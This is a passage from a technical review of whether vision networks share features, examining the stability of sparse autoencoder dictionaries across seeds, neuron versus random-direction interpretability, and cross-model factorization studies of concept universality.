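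The most doubtful assumption is that separately trained networks mix their features in unrelated ways. If two networks mix them in the same way, their Gram matrices are equal and CKA is 1, however severe the superposition. The toy models support the assumption, but results from convolutional networks give some reason to doubt it. Khosla and Williams, and later Kapoor and colleagues, found that neurons usually match better on their original axes than after a random rotation. If the mixing weights were drawn independently from a normal distribution, a rotated set of weights would be just as likely as the original, so rotation would make no difference on average. Networks that mix features independently could still match better on their original axes if each neuron mixed only a few features, because some neurons would then happen to carry nearly the same mixture.

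Longon and colleagues raise the possibility that networks converge on similar arrangements. They cite evidence from Khosla and colleagues that some axes are shared across networks and across brains, and note that such axes need not be interpretable.

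## Whether learned dictionaries are stable enough to serve as a common basis

Autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same network can learn different dictionaries. A poor match between two networks' dictionaries may therefore come from the autoencoders, the networks, or both.

Suppose two networks have the same 1,000 features, and each dictionary recovers a random 700 of them. About 490 features will be in both dictionaries, so 70% of each dictionary's latents will have a match in the other. Two dictionaries trained on the same network would also match at about 70%, so agreement within one network is a ceiling for agreement between networks. With a ceiling of 70%, a cross-network match of 35% suggests that the networks share about half their features, while a match of 70% is compatible with their sharing all of them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*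 provided a ceiling of this kind through repeated extractions from one model.

The ceiling and the cross-network comparison have to use the same score. Within one network, researchers usually compare two latents by the cosine between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Directions from different networks lie in different activation spaces and have no meaningful cosine, so researchers correlate the latents' values across images instead. A ceiling measured in cosines is therefore only a rough guide to how well latents could match across networks.

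### How far two runs on one network agree

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this agreement in large vision models. They trained each kind of dictionary four times on the same ImageNet activations and changed only the random seed. For two dictionaries *D* and *D*′ with *n* directions of length 1, their score is

stability = max (1/*n*) Σᵢ *D*ᵢ · *D*′₍π₍ᵢ₎₎,

where the maximum runs over all one-to-one pairings π. It is the average cosine after the best pairing. For DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 directions, they found:

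| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder, which learns a cutoff for each latent | 0.54 | 89.9% |
| Autoencoder with L1 penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Convex non-negative factorization | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that a score near 0.5 means half the concepts reappear when the seed changes and the other half are new. But the average would also be 0.54 if every direction had turned by about 57 degrees. In one of their examples, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine of no more than 0.58 with any concept in another run.

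The older factorization method is much more stable but loses nearly half the variance. The *archetypal* autoencoder seems to avoid this trade-off.

### Tying directions to the data

In an ordinary autoencoder, a dictionary direction can point anywhere in the activation space. Fel and colleagues require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

*D* = *WC*.

Each row of *C* is an activation, and each row of *W* contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. If *C* contained the activations for one poodle, one spaniel and one lorry, a dictionary direction could lie halfway between the poodle and the spaniel but could not point away from all three.

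DINOv2 produces more than 250 million patch activations for ImageNet, too many to use as rows of *C*. Fel and colleagues grouped them into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centers instead. Averages of these centers can't reach the most extreme activations, so the relaxed version adds a small correction of limited length to each direction. It then reconstructs 89.3% of the variance, almost as much as TopK's 89.5%.

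The constraint also seemed to help autoencoders find the right features. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, such as different gems, and trained dictionaries with exactly one latent per kind of object. On DINOv2 activations, the best single latent for an object detected it with an average accuracy of 94% in the relaxed archetypal dictionaries and 81% in the TopK ones.

Brzozowski and Chung (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026) argue that the stability of archetypal dictionaries comes from their starting point rather than from the constraint. Every archetypal run starts with its directions at the same cluster centers, so two runs have identical dictionaries before training, whereas TopK runs start from different random directions. They distinguish *stability*, agreement at the end of training, from *stabilization*, in which runs that start far apart end up with similar dictionaries,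 and only stabilization is evidence that the activations determine the dictionary.

They separated the two explanations by giving an ordinary TopK autoencoder the shared starting point. The table gives their results for DINOv2, with their distances converted to average cosines:

| Autoencoder | Starting directions | Average cosine | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.57 | 57.3% |
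| Archetypal | Shared cluster centers | 0.76 | 54.2% |
| TopK | Shared cluster centers | 0.93 | 57.0% |

With the same start, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung also tried the archetypal constraint with random starts, but only on Pythia-160m, a small language model. The constraint slowed stabilization there. During training, the distance between two archetypal runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while the distance between two ordinary runs fell to 0.17.

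Brzozowski and Chung also question the use of cosines to compare dictionaries. If all activations share a large average component, all cluster centers point partly in the same direction, and any two dictionaries built from them look similar. The average cosine between DINOv2 cluster centers was 0.30, and it fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues report standardizing the activations, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

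The rebuttal is itself a small study. Its vision experiment used only photographs of rabbits and one choice of settings, and it doesn't address the collage results. Still, it gives good reason not to treat 0.93 as the rate at which independent runs rediscover the same features. A shared start helps someone who wants the same vocabulary each time. Doing the same across two networks would mean starting both dictionaries from the same groups of images, which would build in some of the agreement the comparison is supposed to measure.

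### When one latent becomes three

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries trained on language models. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160m shared 42% of them, and two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160m, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training raised the overlap, but larger dictionaries lowered it.

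One reason learned dictionaries differ is *feature splitting*, in which a latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this by inserting latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Many latents improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while many others made it worse because they duplicated information already there.

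Larger dictionaries can also merge features. A small dictionary might describe a blue square with one latent for "blue" and one for "square". A larger one can have room for a "blue square" latent, and training for sparsity encourages this because one active latent replaces two. Leask and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct dictionary size, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

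Splitting alone can change a matching count. Suppose dogs appear in 30% of images, divided equally among poodles, spaniels and terriers, and that each latent is 1 when its object is present and 0 otherwise. The first dictionary has latents for dogs, cars and lettering. The second, trained on the same network, has latents for the three breeds, cars and lettering. The correlation between the dog latent and any one breed latent is

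(0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1) / √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.51.

If a match requires a correlation of 0.7, only the car and lettering latents match, which is two of the first dictionary's three latents and two of the second's five. If both dictionaries had kept a single dog latent, all three latents would have matched.

Comparing directions gives another count. Suppose the breed directions have a cosine of 0.5 with one another and the dog direction is their average. The dog direction then has a cosine of about 0.82 with each breed, so one-to-one matching pairs it with one of them. The count rises to three of three in the first dictionary and three of five in the second.

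A comparison that allows sums would recover the dog latent exactly, since it equals the sum of the three breed latents. It wouldn't work in the other direction, because no weighted sum of the dog, car and lettering latents picks out poodles. So researchers comparing two networks should at least use dictionaries of the same size and check whether groups of latents match where single latents don't.

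### Whether removing a feature has the same effect

Two latents with the same direction can still be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore tested whether matched latents do the same thing to a vision network's output. The test has four steps:

1. Train five autoencoders on the same layer from different seeds, and pair the latents of every two dictionaries one to one by the cosines of their directions.
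2. Subtract one latent's contribution from every position of an image, run the remaining layers, and record how the output changes. Call this change δ.
3. Do the same with the latent's partner from another dictionary, to get δ′.
4. Over 500 images that the autoencoders had not trained on, compute the error Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖². The pair passes if the error is at most 0.25.

If removing a partner changes the output in the right direction but only half as much, its error is exactly 0.25 and it just passes. Li sampled 128 latents from each dictionary and tested each one's partners in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. In the table, two latents are a close pair if the cosine between their encoder directions and the cosine between their decoder directions both exceed 0.7.

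| Network and layer | Latents per dictionary | Pairs that pass | Close pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 304 of 512 | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 | 368 of 640 |

Chance explains almost none of these passes. When Li matched latents to autoencoders whose directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Autoencoders trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations produced one pass in the two settings that had this control. Shuffling the partners among trained latents produced no passes.

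Dictionary size seems to matter here too. Li developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2, where 41% of pairs passed with dictionaries of 6,144 latents and 70% passed with dictionaries half that size. The low figure for layer 6 is harder to interpret because weak sparsity, rather than depth, could be responsible. The layer 6 dictionaries had 552 latents active at a typical position, compared with 76 for the smaller dictionaries at layer 11.

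At layer 6, about two fifths of the close pairs failed. Li's formula for the error at the edited layer itself, before the later layers run, helps explain why:

error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rc*ρ.

Here *c* is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the latents' values across image positions, and *r* is the ratio of the overall sizes of those values. If the directions are identical and the sizes equal, the error is 2 − 2ρ, which is 0.4 when ρ = 0.8. Li added this check after seeing the main results. It mispredicted the outcome of the full test for 23 to 34 pairs per setting, fewer than a rule based on directions alone. It also outperformed that rule on new images and newly sampled latents.

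Li also tested whether splitting explains the failures, by replacing the single partner with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary. In the breed example, this would rebuild "dog" from the three breeds. In each setting, hundreds or thousands of pairs were not close, and at most 11 of them passed this test. Splitting a latent into finer ones therefore accounts for few of the failures, though a weighted sum can't rebuild "poodle" from a dictionary that has only "dog".

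If only 12% of latents at one layer have an equivalent in another dictionary for the *same* network, we should expect few equivalents in a different network, and finding few tells us little about that network. However, Li's test measures effects, and two latents might have different effects but represent the same nameable concept. Li tried to check this with outlines of labeled objects, but more than 90% of the sampled latents didn't match any labeled object.

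### When joint training creates the agreement

Training one dictionary on several networks avoids the problem of matching separate dictionaries. Thasarathan and colleagues' universal autoencoder imposes alignment during training, which they present as an advantage. But the training may therefore produce some of the sharing they report.

Suppose network 1 has a fur feature, while network 2 has features for dogs, cats and bears but none for fur. The joint loss trains network 2's encoder to produce a code that reconstructs network 1's activations. The encoder can do this by activating the fur latent whenever the dog, cat or bear feature is active. Fur then looks like a shared concept, even though an autoencoder trained on network 2 alone might never have included it. Fur can be read from network 2's activations, but joint training makes it look like one of the network's own features.

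Thasarathan and colleagues also report that universal training uncovers shared representations that autoencoders trained on single networks do not. The joint dictionary may find real features that the separate ones miss, or it may create features that the networks don't have. Because separate dictionaries miss many of each other's latents even on the same network, a latent's absence from one of them is weak evidence either way.

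Three controls help to separate these explanations, and vision researchers have run versions of each:

| Control | What it measures | Vision studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterward | Agreement that training did not reward | Longon and colleagues |
| Untrained networks | Agreement due to the images and the architecture | Chen and Bonner, for principal components; Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, for neurons |
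| Mismatched images | Agreement that remains when the networks' inputs don't correspond | Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, for neurons; Gröger and colleagues, for whole layers of image and language models |

Longon and colleagues found that latents from separately trained autoencoders usually matched better than neurons did, so joint training can't fully explain the agreement between dictionaries. Their scores would be easier to interpret alongside the matching score of two autoencoders trained on the same ResNet50, which would serve as a ceiling.

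The results with untrained networks and mismatched images concern neurons, principal components and whole layers, so they don't measure how much sharing a joint dictionary would show by default. Measuring that would require training a joint dictionary on mismatched pairs of photographs, such as a poodle for one network and a lorry for the other. This would be a particularly good check on firing entropy, which doesn't depend on whether a latent fires on the same images in each network.

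Untrained networks are also a useful check on the dictionaries themselves. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained autoencoders on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A large share of latents recurred across seeds for the trained model, but that share dropped sharply for the random one, even though automatically generated explanations of the random model's latents could still score well.

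### Stable subspaces and frequent latents

One defense of dictionaries is that unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

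The unstable latents filled roughly 60% of the activation space's dimensions, as measured by their *effective rank*, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents also captured the unstable latents of other runs well.

A toy model shows how this could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. They gave 80 of them unrestricted directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe points in a crowded plane about equally well, so each run learns a different set, even though all the runs find the plane.

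The toy model shows that the explanation is possible, but the evidence from GPT-2 is less decisive. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would already capture about 60% of the squared length of any direction, so some agreement between subspaces this large is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent. If it does hold, it supports the geometry view more than the dictionary view, because two networks could share the plane even if nothing in it picks out one direction as "fur".

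Another defense is that the latents a network uses most are the ones that recur. In GPT-2, stable latents were active at 0.44% of positions on average and unstable ones at 0.18%. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired most often recurred in all the other dictionaries and the rarest recurred in none, but many latents with no counterpart fired more often than latents that every dictionary shared. For vision, Li cites a study of SigLIP by Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), which found that the most active latents of five autoencoders were stable. In most of Li's own dictionaries, the latents that passed in all the others explained more variance than random sets of the same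 size, but much less consistently in the smaller dictionaries.

If frequent latents recur more reliably than rare ones, rare concepts will look specific to one network even when both networks have them. The dictionaries could therefore produce part of any link between how common a concept is and how universal it seems.

Repeated training can partly remedy this instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Researchers could build such a dictionary for each of two vision networks before matching them. They would then compare latents known to recur, but they would leave out many rare concepts, and the networks may differ most in those.

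## How the choice of basis changes which concepts look coherent

Two networks can share a direction without sharing a concept, because the direction may mean nothing to a person. Whether a direction is coherent enough to name also depends on the basis, and researchers have disagreed since 2013 about whether neurons are easier to name than other directions.

### Random directions that look like neurons

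A common way to interpret a neuron is to look at the images that activate it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether this works any better for neurons than for random directions. Let φ(*x*) be a layer's activations for image *x*. The top images for neuron *i* are the held-out images with the largest φ(*x*) · *e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is 1 in position *i* and 0 elsewhere. They compared these with the images with the largest φ(*x*) · *v*, where *v* is a random direction.

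"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared the images that most strongly activated individual neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions, first in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, then in AlexNet using ImageNet photographs. The top images for random directions seemed as closely related as those for neurons. For one random direction, the top images shown were all 2s, and the paper described the direction as sensitive to a lower left loop. It concluded that "it is the space, rather than the individual units, that contains the semantic information", an early statement of the geometry view.

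The evidence for this was thin. They showed a few rows for each kind of direction and judged them by eye, without independent raters or a score. Some of their descriptions were also broad. They described one neuron as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", which can fit many sets of digits because it allows either feature. They acknowledged that top images don't explain how a network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

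### Counting concept detectors during a rotation

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced judgment by eye with a score. Its method, which Godfrey and colleagues later used, compares the image regions where a neuron responds strongly with the regions people have labeled as containing each concept. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the two sets of regions overlap enough. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten dog detectors add only one.

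They applied this method to the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. They then gradually applied a random rotation, as Khosla and Williams later did in their matching test. The number of detected concepts fell as the rotation grew and was 80% lower after the full rotation. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation on two AlexNets, one trained on a newer collection of places and the other on ImageNet. The number of concepts fell significantly in both.

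Reversing the rotation before the rest of the network uses the activations restores all of its original outputs. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even though one has detectors for five times as many concepts, so accuracy doesn't guarantee nameable neurons. Godfrey and colleagues' results suggest that the activation function produces them.

This is strong evidence against the claim that neurons are no easier to name than random directions. It doesn't show that the neuron basis is the best one, because a random rotation is a weak baseline. A sparse dictionary might yield more concepts than neurons. A fifth of the concepts survived the rotation, so random directions aren't meaningless.

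### Why looking and scoring disagree

A direction can have coherent top images without being coherent overall. Suppose one neuron responds to fur, one to wheels and one to lettering. Each of these appears in 1% of photographs, never with another, and activates its neuron at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 10. A direction weights the three neurons 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, respectively.

Photographs with fur score up to 7 on this direction, while those with wheels or lettering score no more than 5, so every photograph that scores above 5 is furry. These are only about a tenth of the photographs that activate the direction. Just over a quarter of the rest are furry, and the others show wheels or lettering. Someone who looks at the top 20 photographs would call this a fur direction, but a score based on all the photographs would not support that label.

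A random direction over 256 neurons spreads its weight much more thinly, and its largest weight is typically only about 0.2. Its top images can still be alike because photographs of the same kind of thing tend to have similar activations in a late layer, so they form clusters. The cluster farthest along the random direction supplies most of the top images. With ten digits, one is always farthest, which probably explains the row of 2s. In that case, the coherence comes from how the layer clusters images and has little to do with the direction.

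Scoring against a fixed list of concepts has the opposite weakness: it misses any concept that isn't on the list, and "lower left loop" is unlikely to be on one. Network dissection could therefore undercount the coherent directions in any basis. Undercounting wouldn't explain an 80% drop unless rotation happened to turn listed concepts into unlisted ones, which seems unlikely.

Szegedy and colleagues' result is therefore a better objection to judging directions by their top images than to neurons. It applies equally to dictionary latents, which researchers also often interpret by their top images.

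### Whether coherence scores favor sparse directions

If a dictionary's latents score higher on coherence than a network's neurons, the latents may be closer to human concepts, but several common scoring methods would give them higher scores even if they weren't.

One reason is that some latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on only 20 photographs in a collection of 50,000, all nearly identical pictures of the same kind of fish. Its top 20 images are coherent, even though the latent has done little more than memorize a scene. A neuron that is active on half the collection is scored on only the top 0.08% of the images that activate it, and those may not be typical. Sampling images from each direction's whole range of activations would make the comparison fairer, and would also catch directions like the one for fur, wheels and lettering.

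The number of candidates also affects the comparison. If a layer has 768 neurons and its dictionary has 6,144 latents, the 100 most coherent latents are the top 1.6% of the dictionary, while the 100 most coherent neurons are the top 13% of the layer. Comparing these two groups favors the dictionary even if latents and neurons have the same distribution of coherence scores.

Untrained networks are a useful control too, since Gerasimov and colleagues' explanations of latents from a random language model could still score well. Gorton's evidence for hidden curve detectors is less exposed to these problems because it comes from artificial curves rather than top images.

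### Turning similarities into fifty dimensions

The largest comparison of coherence across vision networks is the study of 162 models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, by Mahner, Roth and colleagues. The models include 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, and the 22,248 photographs show 1,854 categories of object, with 12 photographs of each. For each model, Mahner and colleagues did the following:

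1. They took the activations *z*ᵢ in the second-to-last layer for every photograph *i*.
2. They turned distances into similarities with *S*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²). Like the distances, *S* stays the same when the activations rotate.
3. They looked for a table *W*, with a row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries, that makes *WW*ᵀ as close to *S* as possible.

Each column of *W* is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph expresses it. Two photographs are similar in the model to the extent that they score highly on the same dimensions.

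The value of σ determines how close two photographs must be to count as similar. Mahner and colleagues usually used a σ of 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance between photographs. At 0.5, two photographs at the median distance have a similarity of 0.14, and two at half that distance have a similarity of 0.61. The dimensions therefore mostly describe groups of fairly close neighbors.

Requiring *W* to have no negative entries selects a basis. Without this requirement, any rotation *R* of the columns would work equally well, because (*WR*)(*WR*)ᵀ = *WW*ᵀ. Suppose there are two dimensions, and a photograph of a dog has the values (1, 0) and a photograph of a car has (0, 1). Rotating by even 10 degrees makes one of the values negative, so the dimensions are fixed apart from their order.

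This works only if some photographs lack a dimension entirely. If the photographs instead have the values (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), they can be rotated together by up to about 27 degrees in either direction without any value becoming negative, and every such rotation reproduces the similarities equally well. Every photograph is bright to some degree, so factorization suits brightness less well than fur or dogs.

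The universality scores from the one-to-one matching are averages of squared cosines, and squaring makes them look low. Two dimensions with a cosine of 0.7 score 0.49 before the correction for chance.

### What people saw in the dimensions

The 162 models have 8,100 dimensions between them. Mahner and colleagues grouped similar ones and had people judge one representative from each of 1,059 groups. Each rater saw a dimension's 64 highest-scoring photographs, with no more than one from any category. The rater then chose one of four labels: "semantic" (the photographs share a kind of object or an idea), "visual" (they share a look, such as a color or texture), both, or neither. After people who failed an attention check were excluded, 432 raters remained.

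Raters judged 78% of the least universal dimensions to be neither semantic nor visual, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. They judged 80% of the most universal dimensions to be semantic or both semantic and visual. The share of purely visual dimensions hardly changed with universality. Raters agreed moderately, with the typical rater giving the majority's answer 67% of the time, and they agreed most about the dimensions that had no recognizable pattern.

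The link between universality and meaning also appears without human ratings. WordNet is a dictionary database that arranges words by meaning. The better its word relationships predicted a dimension's values, the more universal the dimension tended to be (a correlation of 0.68). The correlation was 0.62 when the predictions came from a language model's representations of the category names, and about zero when they came from simple image statistics such as brightness, contrast and color.

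The most universal tenth of dimensions also mostly separated one kind of object from another. About 78% of the variation in these dimensions was between categories, whereas in the least universal tenth about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object.

The unnameable dimensions still matter, since universal dimensions contribute no more than others to a model's similarities between images. Within a typical model, the loss from removing a dimension correlated only weakly (0.08) with its universality. Describing a network by shared, nameable concepts would therefore leave out much of what determines which images it treats as alike. Chen and Bonner's finding that most principal components are specific to one network suggests the same.

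The universal dimensions do match human judgments more closely. In one test, people saw three objects and chose the odd one out. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted their choices with 42% accuracy, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The more universal half also better predicted the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques.

### Whether the factorization creates the link

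The factorization itself could make universal dimensions look coherent. When the similarities tightly constrain a dimension, two models that represent the same thing will produce matching dimensions, and people will probably be able to name them. But if the similarities allow the dimensions to be rotated, each model may get a different, arbitrary mixture of features. These mixtures would not match across models or make sense to a rater, even if the models shared the underlying features and people could name them.

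Some of the link probably arises this way, but three results suggest that most of it doesn't. The first is the stability of the dimensions. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the factorization of the same model from different starting points, half of all dimensions had an agreement between 0.75 and 0.90. The average universality in trained models was only about 0.20. Arbitrary rotation can't explain a gap that large for most dimensions, though it might explain the extreme cases, since the least stable dimension scored 0.23. Restricting the analysis to very stable dimensions would show whether the link remains.

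Second, they also predicted each dimension from another model's dimensions with linear regression, which can undo a rotation. The dimensions ranked similarly on the regression scores and the one-to-one scores, with a correlation of 0.82. If the low one-to-one scores had come from arbitrary mixtures of shared features, regression would have raised many of them.

Third, non-negativity doesn't guarantee coherence. The same procedure produced both the dimensions that raters could name and the ones they found meaningless.

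Mahner and colleagues chose σ for each model partly to make the factorization stable, which favors settings in which dimensions are easy to recover. Showing only one photograph per category could also lower the coherence of narrow dimensions. If a dimension responded only to bicycles, its 64 photographs would include one bicycle and 63 other things. But few of the least universal dimensions can be of this kind, because they vary mostly within categories, and a bicycle dimension would vary mostly between them.

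Untrained networks offer a cleaner test. Their average universality was 0.22 when compared with each other, about as high as that of trained models, but only 0.05 when compared with trained models, barely above random noise at 0.03. Untrained networks thus share dimensions with one another, but not the dimensions that trained networks share. Raters should find the most universal untrained dimensions easy to name if the factorization makes any universal dimension look coherent, but not if training is what makes shared dimensions coherent.

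The result also depends on which models are in the comparison. A dimension counts as universal if it recurs in these 162 models, most of which learned from photographs that people had chosen and often labeled. Among 25 networks with the same design, each trained on a different task, those trained to classify objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from images had the least universal. This might mean only that networks trained for human purposes share human concepts. However, neither the training objective nor the data fully explains universality. Among nine transformers trained on the same data, those that learned from captions were no more universal than those that learned from images alone.

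### Orientation compared with objects

Rotating the basis should do less harm to some low-level features than to objects. Suppose two neurons respond to the orientation θ of an edge as cos 2θ and sin 2θ, where the 2 reflects the fact that an edge looks the same after half a turn. A direction that gives them weights of cos φ and sin φ responds as

cos φ cos 2θ + sin φ sin 2θ = cos(2θ − φ).

This is another orientation detector, which responds most strongly at θ = φ/2. Any rotation of the two neurons gives directions that are as coherent as the original ones. But a mixture of a dog neuron and a car neuron is just a detector for dogs and cars, because there is nothing halfway between a dog and a car.

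The advantage is limited because a random rotation of a whole layer mixes orientation with color, texture and everything else the layer represents. Real orientation detectors are also usually more narrowly tuned than a cosine, so a sum of two that prefer very different orientations has two peaks. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations looks like an example of such a sum. Gorton's dictionary partly separated the two orientations.

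Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, measured orientation in vision transformers both with and without a choice of basis. They showed the networks 720 striped patterns with 36 orientations, and recorded the activations at nine depths. They then asked three things:

- Can a linear readout recover the orientation? It could, with more than 95% of the variance explained, in every model and layer they examined.
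- Do patterns with similar orientations have similar activations? This is a form of RSA, so rotating the activations has no effect on it. In most models the score rose in the early layers and then fell. In the DINO models it stayed high until about 60% of the way through the network, while in AIMv2, which learned by predicting the next part of its input, it collapsed after about 10%. In MAE it was still rising at the last layer.
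- What share of the units respond selectively to orientation? Here they needed a basis, and mainly used a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 latents for each layer. Early layers generally had the most selective latents, and MAE kept the most in its later layers.

So all these networks contain information about orientation at every depth, but orientation organizes their geometry only at some depths, which differ between networks. Whether they "share the concept of orientation" in their later layers therefore depends on the measure, since a linear readout suggests that they do and the geometry suggests that they don't.

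The study measures selectivity with an index that runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all orientations, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. This index gives sparse units higher scores. A unit whose response follows 1 + cos 2θ scores 0.5. Subtracting 1 and setting negative values to zero, as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder might, raises the score to 0.79 without changing the network.

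The share of selective units is less vulnerable, because Mohan and colleagues compare each unit's index with its value when the orientations are shuffled. But the index first subtracts a unit's smallest response, so a unit whose response varies smoothly between 100 and 101 is as selective as one whose response varies between 0 and 1. A unit can therefore count as selective even if it responds mainly to something other than orientation.

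The study also used single coordinates of the residual stream as units but gave no figures comparing them with the latents, so it can't show how much the dictionary improves on the original axes. The dictionaries were small by current standards, and each was trained on only 256 photographs. Since dictionaries vary so much between training runs, modest differences between models in the number of selective latents deserve little weight.

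The measure that needed no basis better predicted where to start fine-tuning a network. Mohan and colleagues fine-tuned six networks on nine visual tasks, each time adapting only the layers after a certain depth. The best starting depth was close to the depth where the geometry was most organized by orientation. The share of selective latents and the other predictors they tried predicted the best starting depth poorly.

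Mahner and colleagues' analysis of earlier layers allows a comparison between low-level and high-level concepts. They repeated the factorization and the ratings at three more depths, measured as a fraction of the way through each network:

| Depth | Average universality | Correlation of universality with being nameable | Correlation of universality with semantic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
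| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Second-to-last layer | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

At a depth of 0.1, raters found only 3% of dimensions purely semantic and another 14% both semantic and visual. Yet universal dimensions were already easier to name than the others, so the link between sharing and coherence isn't limited to objects. The averages are hard to compare across depths because each depth has its own set of dimensions, though the first column seems to show that networks share more of their low-level features.

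Ratings may also understate how coherent low-level features are. When most raters called a dimension visual, those who disagreed most often chose "neither". People can easily tell that 64 photographs all show animals, but find it harder to notice that they share a fine texture. Some dimensions counted as incoherent may therefore represent visual properties with no common name.

Other results suggest that the basis matters more for parts and objects than for edges and colors. Brown and colleagues found that rotating early layers did less damage than rotating later ones, and in Longon and colleagues' ResNet50s, a dictionary improved the match in a deep layer but not in a middle one. But both comparisons confound the kind of feature with layer depth. A more direct test would be to rotate early and late layers by the same amount and count how many detectors for colors, textures, parts and objects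 each layer loses.
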